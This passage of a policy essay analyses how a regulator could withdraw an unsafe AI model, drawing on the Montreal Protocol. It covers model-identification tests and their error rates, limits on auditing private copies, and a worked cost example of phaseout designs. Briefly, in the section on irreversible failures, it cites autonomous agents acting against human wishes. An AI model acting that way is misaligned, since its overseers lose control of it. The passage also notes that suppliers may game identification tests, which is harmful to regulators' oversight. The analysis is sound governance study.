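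| Parikh | Identify 14 models from 62 answers each | 98% correct |
| Parikh | The same, after a one-line instruction to the model | 86–89% correct |
| Bruckner | Check a claimed identity among 165 models | 7.3% errors in each direction |
| Bruckner | Name the family a model belongs to | 59.5% correct |
| *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* | Recognise related models in new cases | Usable result in 50% of cases; 50% of related pairs found among these |

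The token-count test had been perfect on the cases its developers used to design it, so a regulator should be wary of any method that nobody has tried on new cases. Token counts were more convincing in the Llama case because the model's answers and its description of itself were consistent with them.

These tests are cheap enough for routine use. Parikh's audit of OpenRouter cost $7.20, and 92 of the 96 services he could score matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one was the false Llama, one was probably the right model with its reasoning mode switched off, and two remained unexplained. Results were much worse for unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 services from three of them, and 11 failed the identity check.

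An error rate of 7.3% is still too high for the test to prove on its own that a product uses the withdrawn model. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 products, 20 of which secretly use the model, and Bruckner's error rate holds for them. The test would flag about 19 of the 20, but also about 72 products that don't use the model, so roughly four in five flagged products would be false positives. The regulator could use the results to narrow an audit from 1,000 products to about 91.

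Many products would also be harder to test than the services in these studies. A referral tool that answers only "urgent" or "routine", for example, cannot answer a question that asks it to name a smell. The inspector would need direct access to its model, or a separate test based on referrals. A supplier that recognises the test may prepare for it, so the regulator should keep some questions secret and repeat the test without warning. A pass applies only to the day of the test, since the supplier can change the model afterwards.

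Models made from a withdrawn one are also hard to identify. Parikh's method can recognize only the models it already covers, and it assigns any other model to its closest relative. He and Bruckner both found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, answers very much like one of the open Qwen models. Parikh points out that this resemblance does not prove that one came from the other. *Reading Between the Lines (2025)* also concludes that a model's ancestry is still difficult to infer reliably from its answers alone.

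### Why nobody can sample the air for weights

All these tests work only if the inspector can query the model, and someone running a private copy need not let anyone else query it. Scientists could detect CFC-11 in air sampled in Hawaii, but a running model releases nothing that spreads around the world and identifies it. A large computing centre uses a lot of electricity, but the amount would not reveal which model it was running, and a small model may need only one ordinary computer.

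Nobody knows how many copies of a published model to expect, so there is also no total to compare with a measurement. Montzka and colleagues had one for CFC-11, because they knew roughly how much the air should contain if countries' reports were true. Undeclared stocks of methyl bromide are also hard to count, but unlike copies of a model, they eventually run out or leak away.

The evidence therefore supports some claims about a withdrawal better than others:

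| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The provider no longer offers the model | Access logs and outside test requests |
| Known deployers have stopped using it | Inventories, network records and random audits |
| Products on the market do not contain it | Declarations, identification tests and audits of suspicious cases |
| Nobody has a working copy | None, once the weights have left the provider's control |

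If the weights never left the provider's machines, auditing those machines and who had access to them could come close to proving the last claim. Otherwise, a regulator that announces the end of a phaseout should say which claim it is making and how it checked. It might report that the hosted service ended on 1 June, that 300 random audits found no remaining use, and that an unknown number of downloaded copies still exist. The public had no comparable account when the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude, and had to rely on officials and Palantir for information even about Maven.

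The checks also have to continue after the final date. Emissions of CFC-11 began to rise about three years after the worldwide ban, when a regulator might well have stopped checking.

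## Phaseout designs compared on one worked example

Checks can show whether deployers kept to a phaseout's timetable, but somebody has to choose it first. A faster phaseout shortens people's exposure to the unsafe system but leaves more of them with no system at all. An invented example lets us put numbers on both effects.

Suppose a county government runs 1,000 workflows, including benefit payments, child-protection referrals and parking letters, on one AI model, and a regulator judges the model unsafe. The county can move 150 workflows a month to a tested substitute, and it counts how many are still on the unsafe model at the start of each month.

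### Exposure and disruption

Exposure is the number of workflow-months the county runs on the unsafe model, with one workflow running for one month counting as one. Disruption is the number of workflow-months with neither the model nor a substitute.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows not yet moved | 1,000 | 850 | 700 | 550 | 400 | 250 | 100 | 3,850 |

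If the county switches the model off overnight, it has 3,850 workflow-months of disruption and no exposure. If it removes the model only as fast as it can replace it, it has 3,850 of exposure and no disruption. Speed is therefore justified when a month of exposure costs more than a month of disruption. (The count is slightly too high, because some workflows move early in the month. A steady flow would give about 3,300.)

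A deadline between those extremes divides the same total differently:

| Model switched off after | Exposure | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | 3,850 |
| 3 months | 2,550 | 1,300 |
| 6 months | 3,750 | 100 |
| 7 months | 3,850 | 0 |

If all the workflows are alike, a three-month deadline can't be the cheapest choice, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose a month of exposure costs £1,500 per workflow and a month of disruption costs £1,000. Switching off overnight then costs £3.85 million, the three-month deadline £5.13 million and the seven-month deadline £5.78 million. Each month of delay raises the total when exposure costs more than disruption, and lowers it in the opposite case until the county has moved every workflow.

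Real workflows vary, and the county can save a great deal by treating them differently. Suppose 200 of them use a dangerous function of the model and cost £5,000 for each month of exposure, while the other 800 cost £200. Exposure now costs £1,160 on average and disruption still costs £1,000, so a manager who looked only at the average would switch everything off overnight and spend £3.85 million.

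The county could instead stop the 200 dangerous workflows on the first day and move them to the substitute before the others. All 200 would be without cover in the first month and 50 in the second, a disruption of 250 workflow-months that costs £250,000. The other workflows would add 3,600 workflow-months of exposure, at a cost of £720,000. The total is £970,000, about a quarter of the cost of the overnight cut-off.

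The county can also reduce the total of 3,850. If it hired enough people to move 300 workflows a month, the total would fall to 2,200. If 300 workflows already had a tested substitute when the order came, the total would fall to 2,000 with no extra staff. Either change would help under any deadline, whereas the deadline only determines how the total is split between exposure and disruption.

### What exemptions add

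Suppose the county exempts the last 100 workflows for two further years. That adds 2,400 workflow-months of exposure and brings the total to 6,250. If the number of exempt workflows instead halves every six months, from 100 to 50, then 25, then an average of 12.5, the addition is only 1,125:

(100 × 6) + (50 × 6) + (25 × 6) + (12.5 × 6) = 1,125

More than half of that comes in the first six months, so the number of workflows exempted at the start matters more than how long the last few remain exempt. The methyl bromide exemptions followed the same pattern.

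The exemptions help only if the 100 workflows have no substitute. If substitutes exist, the county accepts 2,400 workflow-months of danger without any benefit. If there are none for two years, the exemptions prevent 2,400 workflow-months of disruption, while halving the number of exemptions prevents only 1,125 and leaves the other 1,275 disrupted. A reviewer who cuts exemptions by formula, without checking whether substitutes have arrived, may reduce danger only by causing disruption.

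### Five designs

The table applies the calculations to five designs. All except the overnight cut-off have a seven-month deadline. The last column shows what happens if the hardest 100 workflows turn out to have no substitute for two years after the deadline.

| Design | Exposure | Disruption | Extra disruption if 100 workflows have no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight cut-off | 0 | 3,850 | 2,400 |
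| Fixed deadline, no exemptions | 3,850 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Deadline with 100 self-granted exemptions | 6,250 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinking cap on exemptions, with outside review | 4,975 | 0 | 1,275 |
| Dangerous functions stopped first, then staged removal | 3,600, at lower risk | 250 | 2,400 |

An overnight cut-off may not last. The county would have 1,000 workflows without cover in the first month, and officials would face heavy pressure to switch the model back on before anyone had repaired it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o under similar pressure within about a week, even though no essential service was at stake. Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days, but presumably few customers depended on it yet.

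Fixed deadlines tend to slip, or to pass before deployers are ready. Most of the developers in Kim's study replaced a retired model only after the provider had shut it down. The Pentagon twice moved its deadline for removing Claude. Extra time does little harm if the work continues at the same pace. But if it led the county's departments to move 125 workflows a month instead of 150, the removal would take eight months and exposure would rise from 3,850 to 4,500.

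If departments can grant their own exemptions, the likely failure is that too many will do so. If they claimed 300 exemptions instead of 100, those would add 7,200 workflow-months after the deadline, almost twice the exposure of the entire staged removal. US federal agencies used a similar freedom to move some of their AI uses out of the "high-impact" category.

Generous exemptions also penalise those who comply. Some countries that had made progress in replacing methyl bromide felt at a competitive disadvantage when others just applied to keep using it, according to the University of South Carolina's law course notes, *LAWS666 — Unit 10 — Background and Issues*. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, led to a larger dispute of this kind. It did not require China to cut emissions because China counted as a developing country, and American politicians objected that their own economy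 would suffer, as Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* describes. In the county, a department that has paid to move its work may well resent another that has exempted itself, and be slower to cooperate next time.

A shrinking cap with outside review eventually worked for methyl bromide, but the Parties set the first allowances too high and never capped quarantine and pre-shipment treatment. If the county started with 200 exempt workflows instead of 100, the addition would double from 1,125 to 2,250, even if the county halved the number of exempt workflows on schedule. Outside review as slow as the one for methyl bromide would also take longer than the county's whole phaseout.

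Another way to share out a limited allowance is to let users trade it. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for the computing power behind the most advanced AI, enforced by random audits and rising penalties. Trading is expected to move the permits to the most valuable uses. Trading exemptions would suit businesses that can put a price on a month's delay. But if a bank and a children's hospital both wanted the last permit, the bank could probably pay more, even if the hospital needed it much more. A regulator would therefore have to set some permits aside for essential services.

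The fifth design depends on knowing which functions the fault affects. If the county stops one function and the fault also affects others, most of the exposure continues while people wrongly believe they are safe. The restriction may also have limited reach, as when Americans gave up CFC spray cans in the 1970s, years before there was a treaty.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who investigated the Antarctic ozone hole, says that scientists were predicting only a few per cent of ozone loss over a century, but that this was enough to turn Americans away from spray deodorant and hairspray. The market collapsed for American manufacturers, who began to look for substitutes. Solomon added in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, that spray cans accounted for about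 three-quarters of the world's CFC use. Europeans kept using spray cans, however, and European companies gained market share by selling to countries such as India.

Consumers first gave up CFC aerosol sprays, the easiest use to replace, often with a stick deodorant. That order worked well for CFCs because a tonne released from hairspray cans did as much harm as a tonne from refrigerators. An AI deployer may have to start with a use that is harder to replace. If the model's dangerous function is sorting child-protection referrals, the county has to stop that first and can leave the parking letters until last.

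### When one failure could be a catastrophe

Damage to the ozone layer grows roughly with the tonnage released, so the Parties could treat a small remaining use as a small remaining harm. But a single failure of an AI model could be catastrophic, for instance if the model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen. The number of workflow-months then matters because each one is another chance for such a failure.

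Suppose each workflow-month carries an independent 0.01% chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in *n* workflow-months is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Timetable | Exposure | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Staged removal, no exemptions | 3,850 | 32% |
| Exemptions that halve every six months | 4,975 | 39% |
| 100 exemptions for two years | 6,250 | 46% |

If the county stopped the dangerous function first, and each of the remaining 3,600 workflow-months carried a tenth of the original risk, the chance would be about 3.5%. An overnight cut-off would reduce that chance to zero, but the disruption could itself cause a disaster, such as a child left in danger because nobody read a referral.

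With disruption at £1,000 per workflow-month, the overnight cut-off costs £3.85 million. If a disaster would cost more than about £12 million, the cut-off is cheaper than a staged removal with a 32% chance of disaster. A serious attack on a water supply could easily cost more than that, and so could a few preventable deaths if the county values lives as governments usually do.

The weak point of this calculation is the 0.01%, which is invented. If the true figure were 0.001%, a staged removal would carry a 4% chance of disaster, and the overnight cut-off would be worthwhile for any disaster costing more than £100 million. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 98% and the threshold would fall to £4 million. Experts who disagree by a factor of 100 about a model's danger can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same calculation. Measurements could settle much of the equivalent disagreement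 about CFCs.

Stopping the dangerous function first is a reasonable response to such a dispute. It costs the county £250,000 in disruption whichever expert is right, and the county can keep most of its services running while researchers collect better evidence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a similar order for a treaty on AI development, in which governments would immediately limit the computing power used for training and then spend up to five years agreeing on when to relax the limit. He contrasts this with the ozone agreements, which began in 1985 with a convention that required research but no cuts. He argues that governments could safely start that way because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential.

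The assumption of independence is also doubtful. All 1,000 workflows run on the same model, so one newly discovered attack might work against all of them. At the opposite extreme, the fault has a 0.01% chance each month of striking every workflow still running. The chance of disaster over seven months is then 0.07%, far below 32%, but a disaster in the first month would hit all 1,000 workflows at once.

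Shared faults also weaken the case for a shrinking cap. With 100 exemptions for two years, the county runs the model for 31 months instead of seven, and the chance of disaster rises from 0.07% to 0.31%. Halving the exemptions every six months leaves that chance at 0.31%, because the model still runs somewhere in the county until the last month. Fewer workflows would fail at once, which helps if the harm is a set of wrong benefit payments. But if a single running copy is enough to cause the catastrophe, only an earlier final date reduces the risk.

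A deployer should also fear a failure more if no one could reverse it. Solomon suggested asking of any technology "how hard is this thing to unwind if we're making a mistake". *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for this reason, and cites autonomous agents that act against human wishes as a step that may be impossible to undo. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so ozone damage was also slow to reverse, but it built up gradually and governments could tighten the limits as they learned more. Resources for the Future's *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* warns that some experts expect catastrophic AI risks within several years, not decades, which would leave much less time for such corrections.

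### Whether the Montreal Protocol is a good model for AI

People who want governments to cooperate on AI often cite the treaty as an example. Most of them want to restrict AI development in general, which is a much larger task than withdrawing one model. Some objections to comparing the treaty with AI are weaker for that narrower purpose.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who host the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, present the treaty as a kind of blueprint. Competing companies and countries agreed to give up a profitable technology, and they argue that people who consider the current course of AI inevitable will never look for another one. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, cites the CFC phaseout as a precedent and proposes an international body to halt the unchecked advance of the most powerful AI.

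Such accounts can make the treaty look easier than it was. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), the podcast's summary of the episode, says 198 nations gathered in Montreal two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Solomon says only about 25 countries joined at first. The MAGIC proposal calls HFCs the "safer" replacement without mentioning their effect on the climate.

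*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) criticizes many proposals for AI institutions for relying on superficial analogies and neglecting treaty design. It warns that governments may copy an institution that does not fit the problem. The county's calculations illustrate this danger, since an exemption that shrinks slowly suits a fumigant but could be reckless for a model with a shared and catastrophic fault.

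According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists agreed on the danger, alternatives were identifiable and richer countries helped with the costs. People disagree about how ready the alternatives were. Jehn (2026) writes that the major producers supported a phaseout only after finding substitutes, and that the chemical company DuPont was well placed to profit from them. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) puts more weight on the rules. It says DuPont spent years arguing that alternatives were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed the treaty. Solomon calls it an urban myth that the companies had replacements ready.

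Whether the rules on CFCs came before the substitutes matters for AI in general, which has no obvious substitute. If the rules produced the substitutes, a government might restrict a dangerous kind of AI and expect companies to find a safer one. But such a restriction might be impossible to agree on if the substitutes had to come first. The question is less pressing for a single model, because other models can usually do most of its work, although they may have the same fault.

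AI substitutes can also arrive much faster than CFC-free inhalers, which took almost 20 years to make CFC exemptions unnecessary. If a substitute for the county's 100 exempt workflows were ready after six months, they would need only 600 workflow-months of further exposure instead of 2,400. The county would get that reduction only if the exemptions ended when the substitute arrived. If it granted two-year exemptions and never reviewed them, it would allow the other 1,800 workflow-months despite having a substitute.

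**Suppliers.** Solomon estimates that only about a dozen companies made CFCs. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* gives this as one reason ozone was easier to protect than the climate, since fewer companies could block an agreement. The small number of factories also made it possible to monitor production, according to the University of South Carolina notes, though the later CFC-11 violation showed that monitoring had limits.

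The same point came up when Dlal celebrated the treaty's 37th anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader replied that ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and was a misleading guide to AI. Another answered that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading developers in one country, and that pausing them for a while would not be very hard.

The reply is right about hosted models, since a few companies can switch those off, but it is less convincing for AI as a whole. Finke estimates that American models are only about seven months ahead of China's, so a pause in one country might not last long. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* adds that models spread cheaply once developers release the weights.

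The companies that made CFCs could give them up and sell something else. Solomon thinks they did not fight very hard because CFCs were not profitable enough, and she doubts that AI companies will do the same when they expect to earn enormous sums. A company has less reason to resist withdrawing one model than to resist stopping AI development, because it can sell customers another model. It would resist more if the model were its newest and most profitable.

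Rivalry adds to the problem. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI developers may each gain by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. He ranks governing transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons, on an index he describes as heuristic. The Montreal Protocol countered such rivalry because by the early 1990s it covered so much of the world economy that staying outside was costly, according to *Lessons from Ozone*. Villalobos and Maas suggest giving countries access to markets or to some of AI's benefits only if they follow the rules.

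Solomon thinks public pressure is essential and that AI does not yet have enough of it, partly because many people don't understand the technology. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, disputes the importance of public opinion. In an American poll from the winter of 1987–88, after the United States had signed the treaty, ozone loss ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned. Both accounts could be partly right, since shoppers changed what they bought in the 1970s, a decade before the poll. But if Pielke is right, governments could agree to withdraw a dangerous AI system without waiting for a mass movement.

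The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention unusually quickly, in less than three years. Villalobos and Maas point out that the Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after its parent convention. They argue that AI risks may be more immediate or harder to repair than climate change, so a treaty should include specific duties and checks from the start wherever governments already agree.

Even three years is far too long for the county, which could finish its phaseout in seven months. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* argues that traditional treaties may be too slow for AI and that rules must work at "software speed". A treaty could still help if governments agreed on the exemption test, the reviewers and the maximum length of an exemption before any emergency. If a provider or regulator later found a dangerous fault, it could stop the function the same day, and the county would already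 know what it had to prove to keep its other workflows running.
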